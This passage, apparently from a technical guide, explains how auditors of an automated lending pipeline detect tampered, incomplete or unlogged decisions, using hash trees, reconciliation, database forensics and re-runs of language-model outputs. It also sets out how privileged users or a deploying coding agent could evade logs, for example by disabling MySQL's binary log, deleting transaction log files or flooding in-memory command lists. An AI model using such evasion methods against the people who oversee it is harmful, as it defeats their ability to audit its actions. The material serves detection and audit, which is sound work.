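A tree also lets the auditor check that nobody rewrote the log between two visits. Suppose she holds the root from noon, when the log had 5,000 entries, and receives a new root at midnight. The software sends her a small set of hashes that she can use to rebuild both roots. When she rebuilds the noon root, she treats everything after entry 5,000 as empty. If both results match the roots she holds, the first 5,000 entries haven't changed.

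The lender could use a variant of the tree to list its overrides. The software would flag each override in the log and every point above it in the tree. When the auditor asks for the overrides, the software returns them with the relevant parts of the tree and leaves out only branches that have no flag. Because the flags go into the hashes, nobody can remove one without changing the root. If the auditor receives 140 overrides this way, she knows the log contains no other entry flagged as an override.

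This works only if someone outside the lender holds the roots. Otherwise, whoever controls the log could rebuild the tree around altered entries, or show one version to the internal auditors and another to the regulator. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the programs that submit events therefore send each new root to auditors immediately. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest. Publishing the root somewhere public, such as a newspaper, also works.

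The lender could send the root and the number of entries to its external auditor every hour. The message would be tiny, and the auditor could use the number to detect entries cut from the end of the log. Entries written since the last message, about 420 in an average hour, could still be altered. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log's operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. The auditor must therefore give every root some chance of being checked, but a random selection is enough.

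### An intact log can still be incomplete

Suppose the applicant who scored 598 received the loan because somebody overrode the decline, and that the lender sends a root to its external auditor every hour.

| What happened to the override entry | Overrides in the log | Check against the outside root | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software wrote it and nobody touched it | 141 | Passes | None |
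| Somebody deleted it after the root went out | 140 | Fails | Integrity |
| Logging was off, so the software never wrote it | 140 | Passes | Completeness |
| The person used a route that never writes entries | 140 | Passes | Completeness |
| An overloaded logger dropped it before adding it to the tree | 140 | Passes | Completeness |

Hash chains and Merkle trees prove that nobody has changed the entries they cover since an outside party received the hash. They provide no evidence about events that were never logged.

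In *Database Memory Forensics*, Wagner, Nissan and Rasin make the same objection to hash chains and append-only files, which accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. A privileged user can bypass these protections by suspending logging. If a settings alert records the suspension, the auditor at least knows which minutes to examine. To find out what happened then, she needs another record or traces that the change left in the database's storage.

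### Entries lost under load

Loggers also drop entries when nobody interferes with them. The problem is well documented for system-level records, in which the operating system or network lists programs started, files opened and hosts contacted. Auditors rely on these records to check other logs. A busy computer can produce events faster than the logging program can save them. The unsaved events wait in a buffer, a reserved area of memory, and the logger loses some when the buffer fills up.

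*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) measured how many events audit tools lose by running programs that generate a known number of events and counting the records. On a simulated mail server, the research tool CamFlow lost about 66% of the events counted, and another, PROVBPF, lost about 98%. The standard Linux audit program, auditd, lost none, but the test programs ran five to eight times slower. The tests were fairly gentle because each program did one thing at a time. The paper also reports that roughly 80,000 to 90,000 auditd records were still in memory when a test program stopped. An intruder with enough privileges could erase such records before they reached the disk.

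Zhao and colleagues applied much heavier loads. They ran seven stress tests, each with 16 threads (streams of work running at once), and repeated each experiment 30 times.

| Logging system | Log data lost across the seven tests |
| --- | --- |
| QuickLog2, which adds tamper-evident signing to auditd | 31–98% |
| eAudit, without signing | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's signing method added | 10–52% |
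| Nitro, with signing built in from the start | 0–2.2% |

Adding signatures to eAudit made its entries harder to alter unnoticed, but eAudit then lost many more of them. A lender that adds hash chains to an existing logger could improve the log's integrity but make it less complete, so it should repeat its counts at peak load after the change. Nitro's low losses suggest that a logger can achieve both if its developers design for both. However, Nitro's own developers ran these tests, and they measured losses only under extreme load.

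Losses can be large in ordinary use too. In *WOOTdroid*, Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran their own recorder alongside ftrace, a general-purpose Linux recorder, on Android phones while a script sent 1,000 inputs to each of 100 popular apps. On average, 37.75% of the events that either recorder caught appeared only in the new tool's record, and 4.27% only in ftrace's. Each recorder therefore missed at least the share that only the other caught, and may have missed more, because this comparison can't reveal events that both missed.

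When ftrace's buffer fills up, new events overwrite old ones, so an auditor reading its output alone would see no sign of the loss. To compare the records, Althaus and colleagues first had to align the clocks, because ftrace counted time from when the phone started. The events had no shared identifiers, so the researchers matched them by process, type and content, and matching errors may explain some of the difference. The percentages come from phones and won't carry over to loan servers.

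Some tools count the events they drop. The Linux audit system has a "lost" counter, which reads 1,351,280 in an example from the software company Mirantis' help page, *The auditd events cause 'backlog limit exceeded' messages*. The auditor should read this counter at the start and end of the day before relying on the system-level record. Any increase means the record is incomplete, although the counter doesn't identify the missing events.

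The usual remedies are to enlarge the buffer or monitor fewer events. Mirantis suggests both, and both are in the documentation for Falco, a security monitoring tool. A larger buffer is safer for an audit, because monitoring fewer events reduces accidental losses by deliberately leaving some events out. If the lender monitored fewer events, it would have to check its coverage table for paths left without an independent record.

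## Matching decisions, logs and stored data

A log can pass every test for gaps and still be missing an override, so the auditor next compares it with records from other systems. In this step, called reconciliation, she matches two records of the same events item by item and explains every difference.

The matching has to run in both directions. Matching each loan in the booking system to a logged approval reveals loans that somebody paid out without one. Matching each logged approval to a booked loan reveals approved applicants whose loans somebody stopped. The first check alone would miss the stopped loans because they have no booking to start from.

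### Fourteen unexplained approvals

On the day under examination, the model approves 6,200 applications. Of the 140 logged overrides, 90 turn a decline into an approval and 50 turn an approval into a decline. The auditor therefore expects

6,200 + 90 − 50 = 6,240

bookings. The booking system has 6,252.

The totals suggest that 12 loans lack an approval. Matching the applications one by one gives a different result.

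| Result of matching | Applications |
| --- | --- |
| Logged approval and a booking | 6,233 |
| Booking without an approval that day | 19 |
| Approval without a booking yet | 7 |

The totals differ by only 12 because the 7 approvals without a booking offset 7 of the 19 bookings without an approval. The pipeline approved five of those 19 loans shortly before midnight and the booking system opened the accounts after midnight, so their approvals are dated the day before. The other 14 loans have no logged approval, and one of them went to the applicant who scored 598.

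The figures 12 and 14 are close only by chance. If 19 approvals had been waiting for a booking instead of 7, the booking system would have held exactly 6,240 loans, including the same 14 unexplained ones, and an auditor who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

Some of the 14 may be authorised repairs, so the auditor first searches the repair tickets. The log may also have lost some override entries. If three entry numbers are missing, as in the earlier example, lost entries can explain at most three of the 14.

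The 7 approvals go on a list of open items for the next day. Most should get a booking soon. If one never does, the applicant may have withdrawn, or somebody may have stopped the payout without logging it.

This comparison misses some kinds of intervention. If a loan officer inflates an applicant's income or an engineer lowers the cut-off, the approval in the log will still match a loan in the booking system.

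### Rules for matching

The auditor should set the matching rules before she sees any results, because changing them afterwards is an easy way to hide an awkward case.

A good key for matching records is one that software assigns before the decision and that both systems store unchanged, such as the lender's application number. Names are worse because two applicants can share one and staff can misspell them. Even the application number is weak if a clerk types it into the booking system, because the clerk could hide an unapproved loan by entering the number of someone else's approved application.

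The auditor can catch this by matching each approval to at most one booking and checking that the account holder is the applicant. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (2017) presents a way to audit servers that similarly requires a one-to-one match between log entries and the server's operations.

Both systems need the same daily cut-off time, and the auditor has to allow for the normal delay between approval and booking. If the lender's loans always reach the booking system within two days of approval, a booking can match an approval from the past two days. With a much longer window, a payout today could match an approval that expired last month.

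Yesterday's list of open items should also show all five loans approved that day as awaiting a booking. If one is missing, somebody may have added its approval to yesterday's log afterwards. An outside copy of the log's hash chain would also expose that change.

The application number and the decision must match exactly, but amounts sometimes differ for good reasons. Suppose the lender approves €10,000 and books €10,150 because it adds a fee of 1.5%. It is safer to calculate the fee and require an exact match than to allow any difference up to 2%. With that allowance, a clerk could add €50 to each of 6,000 such loans, or €300,000 in total, without causing a mismatch. Where rounding makes an exact match impossible, the auditor can add up the differences, because rounding errors should roughly cancel out while deliberate additions would accumulate.

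Auditors need to check duplicates because only some are harmless. If a scoring server sends an approval to the log and gets no reply, it may send the approval again. Both entries have the same identifier, so the auditor can drop one. Two loan accounts for one approval are more serious, because the applicant may have received the money twice.

Differences in format can also create false mismatches. Nissan and Wagner first convert all values to a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter. They then match on the key and the value and ignore the time, so that slow clocks and batch writes don't cause false mismatches.

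However, an auditor who ignores the time may match a booking with a decision that had already been reversed. Suppose an underwriter overrides a decline at 10:00, a colleague reverses the override at 15:00, and both actions are logged. If a clerk pays out the loan at 17:00, the 10:00 approval does not justify the payout, because the application was declined again at 15:00. The auditor should therefore match each booking with the last logged decision before it.

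Reversals in the booking system raise a similar problem. If the auditor nets bookings against their cancellations before matching, a loan paid out in the morning and removed from the books in the evening will drop out of the comparison. She should match every booking first, then link any cancellation to it.

### Snapshots and change feeds

The booking system shows that the 14 applicants received loans but not how they got them. The decision table in the lender's database holds the current decision for each application, which can narrow down the possible explanations.

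| Decision log | Decision table | Booking system | Likely route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined | Approved | Loan | Somebody changed the table, and the booking system acted on it |
| Declined | Declined | Loan | Somebody paid out the loan directly, or changed the table and later changed it back |

To separate the two routes in the second row, the auditor needs the table's history. One way to get it is to copy the table at regular intervals and compare each copy, or snapshot, with the one before. Every row that differs should have a log entry that explains the change.

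Snapshots work with any database but show only the net change between two copies. If an administrator changes a decision at 10:05, the system pays out at 10:20, and the administrator restores the old value at 10:40, the snapshots from 10:00 and 11:00 are identical.

A change feed would show both changes. Most databases keep a transaction log, a list of changes that they use to recover after a crash. A change feed reads this log and copies each change to another system. Debezium, a program that produces such feeds, starts with a snapshot of the tables and then follows every change to a row. It regularly records its position in the transaction log so that it can resume after a failure.

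The type of feed determines whether an auditor can see earlier values. In Microsoft's SQL Server database, change data capture stores the data that changed, so an auditor could see a decision go from declined to approved and back. Change tracking, a separate feature with a similar name, records that a row changed but doesn't keep the earlier values.

A feed of changes read from the database's transaction log is a useful second record because it doesn't depend on the audit log. If an administrator switches off auditing and edits a decision from the console, the database normally still writes the edit to the transaction log, and the feed picks it up.

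But the feed misses any change that never reaches the transaction log. The MySQL manual page *SET sql_log_bin Statement* describes a setting that lets a privileged user turn off the binary log, which MySQL feeds normally read, for one session. The setting's legitimate use is to make changes that other copies of the database shouldn't receive. MySQL also doesn't assign transaction identifiers to changes made this way, so an auditor won't find a gap in the identifiers.

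An administrator can also delete part of the transaction log. *MemTraceDB* (Nissan, 2025) describes how to do this in MySQL by starting a new log file, making the change, starting another file and then deleting the file that recorded the change. A feed that had already copied the change would keep it, but a feed that ran once an hour could miss it.

In SQL Server, a server administrator can disable change data capture for a whole database, and a database owner can disable it for one table. A routine migration can also disable it, because when someone restores the database on another server, SQL Server by default turns the feature off and deletes its related information.

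However, change data capture makes the underlying log more complete in one respect. Skorlinski (2010) explains in *Transaction Log File Considerations when using Change Data Capture* that when the feature is enabled, SQL Server fully logs operations it would otherwise log only minimally. This helps with large imports.

The lender can test its feed by applying every change in it to last night's snapshot and comparing the result with tonight's snapshot. If a row differs, somebody changed it and the feed didn't record the change. This test would expose an edit made with the binary log off, unless the administrator restored the old value before the second snapshot.

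### Recovering deleted rows

When an intervention has bypassed both the audit log and the feed, some evidence may remain in the database's own files. A database usually marks a row as deleted instead of erasing it, and reuses the space later. For a while, forensic specialists can therefore read the old row from the raw bytes, which they call carving.

These leftovers are hard to fake because other parts of the database hold references to each row, and many databases store checksums that reveal damaged pages. Anyone who edits the files directly has to keep all of this consistent, or the database may crash.

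In 2017, Wagner and colleagues built DBDetective, a tool that compares data left on disk and in memory with the audit log. A carving program first recovers rows from copies of the disk and memory and labels each one active or deleted. DBDetective then searches the log for a command that could have deleted each deleted row.

In one example, a customer table has three deleted rows and the log has two deletion commands. One command deleted all customers in Chicago, and the other deleted all customers whose names start with "Chris".

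| Deleted customer | Fits "in Chicago" | Fits "starts with Chris" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Christine, Chicago | Yes | Yes | Explained |
| 3, Christopher, Seattle | No | Yes | Explained |
| 4, Thomas, Austin | No | No | No logged command explains it |

DBDetective can't tell which command deleted Christine, but that doesn't matter here. Somebody deleted Thomas without leaving an entry in the log.

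DBDetective checks active rows against logged insertions in the same way. It treats an update as a deletion followed by an insertion. If an unexplained deleted row and an unexplained new row share an identifier, it reports an unlogged update. It can match only logged updates that set a field to a fixed value, so if a logged command raised every income by 5%, it couldn't match the new figures to that command and would presumably raise false alarms.

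A more serious weakness is that DBDetective can wrongly attribute an unlogged deletion to a logged command if the deleted row fits that command's condition. In a test on a MySQL table of 100,000 rows, Wagner and colleagues deleted two rows with one command and removed its log entry, and deleted ten rows with another command and kept its entry. The carving program recovered all 12 deleted rows, but DBDetective flagged only one of the two unlogged deletions because the other row fit the logged command's condition.

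Wagner and colleagues argue that such errors matter only if they hide every row the attacker deleted, since one unexplained row is enough to raise suspicion. That is right for an auditor who only wants to know whether the log is complete. But a lender also has to find out which applicants an intervention affected, and here the tool found one of the two affected applicants.

Broad commands make false matches more likely. If the lender's nightly job deletes every offer older than 30 days, an auditor could attribute the loss of any old offer to that job, even if someone else deleted it. More frequent snapshots help because the auditor compares each change only with commands logged since the previous snapshot.

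The lender could also log how many rows each command changed. In the MySQL test, 11 recovered rows matched a command that had deleted 10, so a logged count would have shown one extra deletion. This works only while all the deleted rows are recoverable.

### How long the traces last

Deleted rows disappear as the database reuses their space. To measure how quickly, Wagner and colleagues made an unlogged deletion and an unlogged update to a 9,000-row table in an Oracle database. They then simulated ordinary work in rounds, deleting 10 rows and inserting 20 in each. After two rounds, DBDetective still flagged both changes. In the third, a new row overwrote the deleted one, and the tool could no longer detect the deletion from the table alone.

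An index is a sorted list of the values in one field of a table, with a pointer from each value to its row. Old entries tend to outlast the rows they point to. In the Oracle test, two indexes still held values from the overwritten row. From these, the researchers rebuilt two of the row's three fields and showed that no logged command explained the deletion.

Deliberately overwriting the row that DBDetective had flagged gave a similar result in MySQL. The indexes still contained the old name and one other value, and would have kept them until the database rebuilt the indexes.

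In the researchers' test, MySQL immediately wrote an updated row over the old one. The new row was shorter, so the last 13 characters of the old row remained. The lender records decisions as "declined" or "approved", which both have eight letters, so changing one to the other would leave no such remainder. The auditor would need an index on the decision field, because the index might still hold the old value.

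Carving is also slow. The program read Oracle's files at 1.1 MB a second on an ordinary magnetic disk, and at that rate a 100 GB database would take about 25 hours. Newer hardware should be faster, but the auditor should still save a copy of the files immediately and analyse it later.

### RADAR and the trusted administrator

DBDetective works on relational databases, which store data in tables. RADAR, the February 2026 method by Nissan and Wagner, applies the same idea to the NoSQL databases that many newer systems use. These store documents or key-value pairs, often in undocumented formats. RADAR's carving program works out the layout of an unfamiliar database from the raw bytes, and RADAR then compares the recovered records with the application's audit log.

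RADAR distinguishes three roles:

- The application user works only through the application, which controls and logs what the user does. Nissan and Wagner assume that this person is honest.
- The DevOps engineer builds and deploys the application and controls its settings. This is the suspect, who doesn't have full control of the operating system.
- The system administrator has that control. RADAR trusts this person to watch the database files and take the snapshots.

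The separation gives the auditor evidence that the engineer can't remove. The operating system records which program wrote to the database file, and the system administrator can lock the monitoring rules until the next restart. At the lender, a coding agent that can deploy software belongs in the same untrusted role as the engineer.

How RADAR searches for changes depends on how the database stores them. Some databases write each new version of a record to a new location and leave the old version behind for a time, so one snapshot may contain both. Others overwrite records in place, so RADAR compares snapshots from before and after the change. To save time, it hashes each page and examines only the pages whose hashes differ.

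Nissan and Wagner timed RADAR on ten NoSQL databases and report detection results for six of them.

| Databases | Unlogged change | Condition of the old data | What RADAR reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZODB and NitriteDB | 10 deletions | Still in the file | 10 deletions |
| ZODB and NitriteDB | 1 update and 1 insertion | Removed by a clean-up | 2 insertions |
| LMDB and MDBX | 10 deletions | Still in the file | 10 deletions |
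| LMDB and MDBX | 10 updates | Still in the file | 10 updates |
| LMDB and MDBX | The same 10 updates | Overwritten by 5,000 new records | 10 insertions |
| LiteDB and Berkeley DB | 1 update | Available in an earlier snapshot | 1 update |

RADAR found every unlogged change in these tests and correctly matched the logged deletions that the researchers mixed in. When the old data was gone, it still flagged the right records but mistook updates for insertions, so an auditor would know which record to investigate but not its earlier value.

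The tests favoured RADAR in some ways. In the LMDB and MDBX update test, the researchers kept a read operation open so that the database couldn't reuse the old pages before the first snapshot. They also didn't test an unlogged deletion followed by a clean-up. In that case neither the record nor its remains would be in the file, so RADAR couldn't detect the deletion by searching a single snapshot.

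Matching in the other direction, from the log to storage, should catch such a deletion. If a record has a logged insertion and no logged deletion but is missing from storage, it disappeared without a log entry. RADAR's published algorithms for a single snapshot start from the recovered records and don't include this step.

The algorithm for two snapshots goes through the pages of the earlier snapshot, so as written it would overlook a record inserted on a page that the database added later. The researchers tested this method only on an update.

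Matching can also miss an unlogged change that restores an earlier value. Suppose the pipeline approves an applicant, an underwriter overrides the approval and somebody later restores it without logging the change. Once a clean-up has removed the old versions, only "approved" remains in storage. RADAR accepts any logged insertion or update with that key and value, so it would match the record to the pipeline's original entry and miss the later change. The auditor should compare the stored decision with the latest log entry for each of the lender's 50 daily applications in which an override removed an approval.

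Nissan and Wagner report speeds of 31.7 to 397 MB a minute. Each speed is the combined size of the recovered data and the log divided by the total time, and doesn't measure how fast RADAR processes a database file. Each test database started with a million records, the number of decisions the lender makes in 100 days. Six of the ten databases took less than three minutes, but the other four took 64 to 78 minutes. Realm, one of those four, took almost 76 minutes for a file of only 159 MB.

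RADAR's main assumption is that the system administrator is trustworthy. A dishonest administrator could alter the database files, stop the monitoring or provide a false snapshot. Nissan and Wagner exclude such attacks from their study and suggest requiring two people for administrative access. At a small lender, the same person may deploy the software and run the servers, so neither the log nor the snapshots would be independent of that person.

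They also leave three cases for future work: encrypted databases, cloud services, and databases spread over several machines. Lenders often encrypt stored data, so an auditor should check that carving is possible before relying on it.

### Traces in memory

Reading data usually changes nothing on disk, but the database must first load the data into memory. An unlogged read can matter to an auditor if, for example, somebody searched the declined applications shortly before one of them became a loan.

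In *Database Memory Forensics*, Wagner and colleagues looked for unlogged reads in copies of a database's memory. They ran an ordinary query, read a whole table of parts with logging switched off, and then ran another ordinary query, copying the memory after each step. In both Oracle and MySQL, the second copy contained a pattern that didn't match the logged query. In MySQL, the logged query had looked up parts through an index, but memory held traces of a full table scan. The third copy no longer showed this because the last query had overwritten it.

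Traces can last much longer if ordinary work doesn't disturb them. In a second test, the researchers looked up a single row and then ran up to 1,000 ordinary queries. Oracle still had the telltale pages in memory after all 1,000, which took almost four hours. In MySQL, ten queries hid the lookup because they loaded the same pages. An auditor therefore has to test how long this evidence lasts under the lender's own workload rather than use a fixed time limit.

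Wagner and colleagues assume that the memory copy is trustworthy and that different people administer the servers and the database. If the database runs on a virtual machine, whoever controls the host computer can copy the memory from outside.

MemTraceDB recovers the text of the commands. Nissan found that MySQL kept about 9,997 recent commands, including changes to data, in a list in memory, and proposes taking snapshots often enough that the list doesn't overflow. If each application at the lender leads to 20 database commands, the list would fill in about 72 minutes at the average rate of 6.94 applications a minute, and in about 55 minutes at the daytime rate of 9.1.

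However, frequent snapshots may not be enough. Once the list was full, MySQL wrote each new command over the first entry and left the other 9,996 unchanged. This suggests that later snapshots would show the same old commands plus only the latest one, unless something emptied the list in between, as Nissan did before each experiment. An administrator could exploit this by filling the list with harmless commands before making a change. The change would then stay in the list only until the next command replaced it.

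The results come from a single-author preprint that reports tests on MySQL 8.0.39. MemTraceDB finds the list by its distance from a known point in memory, and that distance may differ in other MySQL versions.

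## Re-running decisions to find overrides and changed settings

Matching can show that records agree, but not that the model made the decision they contain. If an administrator changes an applicant's decline to an approval in the decision log, the decision table and the booking system, the three records will still match. To catch the change, the auditor re-runs the decision by feeding the logged inputs through the logged version of the system and comparing the result with what happened.

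### How to re-run a day's decisions

1. Freeze the inputs as logged. A fresh request to the credit bureau would return today's credit history, so the auditor uses the one the pipeline received at the time. She also sets the clock back, because some inputs, such as length of employment, depend on the date.
2. Load the logged model, rules and settings. For application 48213, these are model 7.2 and a cut-off of 620, with the same versions of the supporting software.
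3. Run every application on a separate machine that can't send offers or change live records.
4. Compare each result with the final outcome, which for an approved applicant is a loan in the booking system. The seven approvals still waiting for a booking count as approved for now.
5. Find the cause of each difference.

The decision log is not enough for step 4, because it lists as declined the 14 loans that had no approval, and the re-run would decline them too.

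Some decisions may lack the records needed to re-run them. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes rating each logged decision as possible, degraded or impossible to replay, and listing the missing evidence. The lender could do this before re-running any decisions and report how many it had to leave out. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for replaying the work of AI agents, recommends refusing a replay when something it needs is missing, rather than running a weaker one without saying so. Its exact mode requires the original model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software package, data and environment. Even with all of these, the output is guaranteed to be identical only if the original run involved no randomness.

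Comparing hashes takes less compute than re-running the model but proves less. In *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026), a replay reloaded the stored output and policy for one decision and recomputed three identifiers, all of which matched. This confirms that the stored output leads to the stored decision under that policy. Because the replay doesn't re-run the model, it wouldn't reveal whether the stored output was false.

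### Sorting the 154 differences

On the day under examination, 9,846 of the 10,000 outcomes agree with the re-run and 154 differ.

| Cause of the difference | How the auditor confirms it | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged override | The log has an override entry with the same old and new values | 140 |
| Version mismatch | Another model version or cut-off reproduces the outcome | 0 |
| Changed input | An earlier or later value of the input reproduces the outcome | 0 |
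| Random variation | Repeated runs on the same inputs give both outcomes | 0 |
| Unexplained | No check reproduces the outcome | 14 |

The auditor should test a plausible cause before accepting it. If she suspects that one server was still running model 7.1, she should re-run its decisions with 7.1 and see whether the differences disappear. If they do, she has explained the outcomes but also found a new fault, which is that the log recorded the wrong version.

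In the re-run, the applicant who scored 598 scores 598 again. This tells the auditor that the model didn't approve the 14 loans on the logged inputs. Something after the scoring step approved them, whether a person, a script, an agent or a fault in the booking software.

Each of the 140 logged overrides should also produce a difference between the re-run and the final decision. If the log shows that an applicant was declined and then approved by override, but the re-run approves them, either the inputs or the model have changed since the original decision, or the override entry is false.

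To detect an unauthorised change to the settings, the auditor needs to re-run the decisions with the approved settings as well as the logged ones. Suppose the approved cut-off is 620, but an engineer lowers it to 600 from 13:00 to 17:00, and the pipeline correctly logs 600 with every decision. A re-run with the logged cut-off will agree with every outcome. At 9.1 applications a minute, about 2,180 arrive in those four hours. If 3% of them score between 600 and 619, a second re-run at 620 will produce about 65 extra differences, all from that afternoon and within that narrow range of scores.

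### Edits made before logging

Suppose an applicant's payslip shows a monthly income of €2,400, which would give a score of 611. A loan officer enters €2,600 instead, the score rises to 624, and the pipeline logs €2,600 and approves the loan. When the auditor re-runs the decision with the logged income, she also gets 624 and an approval, so the case is among the 9,846 that agree.

The loan that the officer at the European bank booked after cutting the applicant's recorded liabilities to €10,000 would also pass. A re-run tests whether the output follows from the logged inputs, but it can't test whether those inputs are true.

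An auditor can fix this by re-running the decision with figures from an independent record. With the €2,400 income from the payslip, the score falls to 611, so the auditor learns that the original income figure was wrong and that the error changed the decision. This doesn't work for incomes that staff confirm by phone, because the lender has no second record of them.

### Why a language model may answer differently

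The lender's scoring model is a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same score. But the agent that reads payslips might use a language model to label each job "permanent" or "temporary". If the score depends on that label, a re-run may produce a different label, and therefore a different score, even though nobody intervened.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

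Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation but doesn't always remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models as judges of other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which includes credit decisions among its audit scenarios, found that two small models were fully consistent at temperature zero, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time.

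The remaining variation comes partly from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the batch's size can change the order of the additions. A lender's result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

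These differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

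One changed token can alter the rest of a reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies.

Testing with texts of only one length can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but with 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 slightly shifted the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps. The lender should test with payslips of the lengths it normally receives.

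The software that runs the model matters even more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models at temperature zero on the same type of hardware, one request at a time, and changed only that software. Benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 percentage points, and one program gave a different answer from the reference program on 27% of 1,319 maths questions. If the lender's log names the model but not the software that ran it, an auditor could easily mistake such a difference for an intervention.

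Some servers can remove the effect of batching. One method fixes the order of the additions whatever the batch size, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues found that this cuts the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. Their system, CoRun, pads batches to a constant size while the model generates its reply, and handles 15–324% more work than the fixed-order method. *LLM-42* (2026) runs the model normally, then recomputes recent tokens in a fixed-size group and rolls back if they differ. CoRun's guarantee doesn't cover changes in hardware, number format or software version, so the lender would still have to log all three.

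### Repeated runs and tolerance bands

Suppose the payslip label changes in 1% of re-runs and each change would reverse the decision. On 10,000 applications, the auditor should expect about 100 differences, give or take about 10, even if nobody intervened. Fourteen real interventions would be hard to see among them.

The lender can avoid most of this by logging the label that the model returned. The auditor can then use the logged label to re-run the scoring exactly, and check the labels separately. The log must also show whether the label came from the model. In the experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the software supplied a default decision, such as "investigate", when it couldn't find a valid one in the model's reply. The records didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's answers.

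To check a doubtful label, the auditor can run the payslip through the model 100 times. If the logged label never appears, its chance of appearing in any one run is probably below 3%, because a label with a 3% chance would fail to appear in 100 runs only about 5% of the time. But among 10,000 applications, some unlikely labels will appear by luck, so one rare label is weak evidence of an intervention.

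Fewer runs may be enough at low temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether a model refused requests consistently. A single run agreed with the result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. With three runs at temperature 1, agreement rose to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the five runs include the one or three runs compared with them.

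Comparing repeated runs uses only the final label. Karvonen and colleagues get more information from each reply by measuring how far the recorded tokens are from the ones the model should have chosen. They feed the prompt and the recorded reply through the model in one pass, without generating a new reply, to get the model's token scores at every position. The scores at each position depend on the recorded text before it, so an early difference between the recorded token and the model's choice doesn't cause later ones.

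Random sampling would normally make such a comparison loose. However, many programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random number that the program generates from a starting value called a seed. If the log includes the seed, the auditor can reproduce the random numbers. She then calculates the gap

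δ = z_best − z_recorded

where z_best is the highest total in her own run and z_recorded is the total for the token in the log. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero.

Suppose "permanent" has a total of 14.2 in the auditor's run, but the log says "temporary". Rounding could explain the difference if "temporary" has a total of 14.1, but almost certainly not if it has 9.0. To decide how large a gap to accept, the auditor measures the gaps in runs she knows are honest, preferably on the same hardware, and uses their range as a tolerance band.

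In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the method distinguished the correct model from a copy quantised to 4 bits (compressed to make it cheaper to run) with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The method did worse when the honest runs came from different types of hardware, because the tolerance band had to be wider. For one model, it then missed a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. It also missed a bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored good performance. An auditor looking for a single edited label should also give these gaps more weight, since averaging over a long reply would hide the edit.

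### Checking whether an interface still serves the same model

A lender that uses a commercial model through a provider's interface usually can't run these checks, because it doesn't have the weights. The provider may also replace the model without notice. The lender can still test whether the interface behaves as it did before.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a test that compares replies from a trusted copy of the model with replies from the interface, then calculates whether both sets could plausibly come from the same source. The test is weak at detecting small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, for smaller models, it detected quantised copies less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. Running the same model on different software could also give a false result.

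Some interfaces return the probability of each token, which makes testing much easier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these probabilities to detect a model that had received one extra step of training. But only 23% of the reachable interfaces on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a test that needs only the text of the replies. It uses the near-ties that make re-running difficult. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps five that produce more than one answer. The top tokens for these prompts are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model will usually make it choose the same one every time. The tester records 50 answers to each prompt, then later collects three new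 answers to each and compares them with the original 50.

If two answers are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so using one prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

In controlled tests on nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year, while the two-sample test reached 0.61 at the same price. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial interfaces daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one model were redirected to an entirely different model. The other seven changes had no similar confirmation, so it is unknown how many were false alarms.

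A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. To detect this, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. They first estimate one temperature for the whole set of replies, which accounts for most harmless differences in settings, and then count the replies that are still unusual. They base the alarm threshold on the strictest of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

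Mei and colleagues tested real interfaces to two models. To simulate dishonest providers, they replaced 10% of the replies with those of another model.

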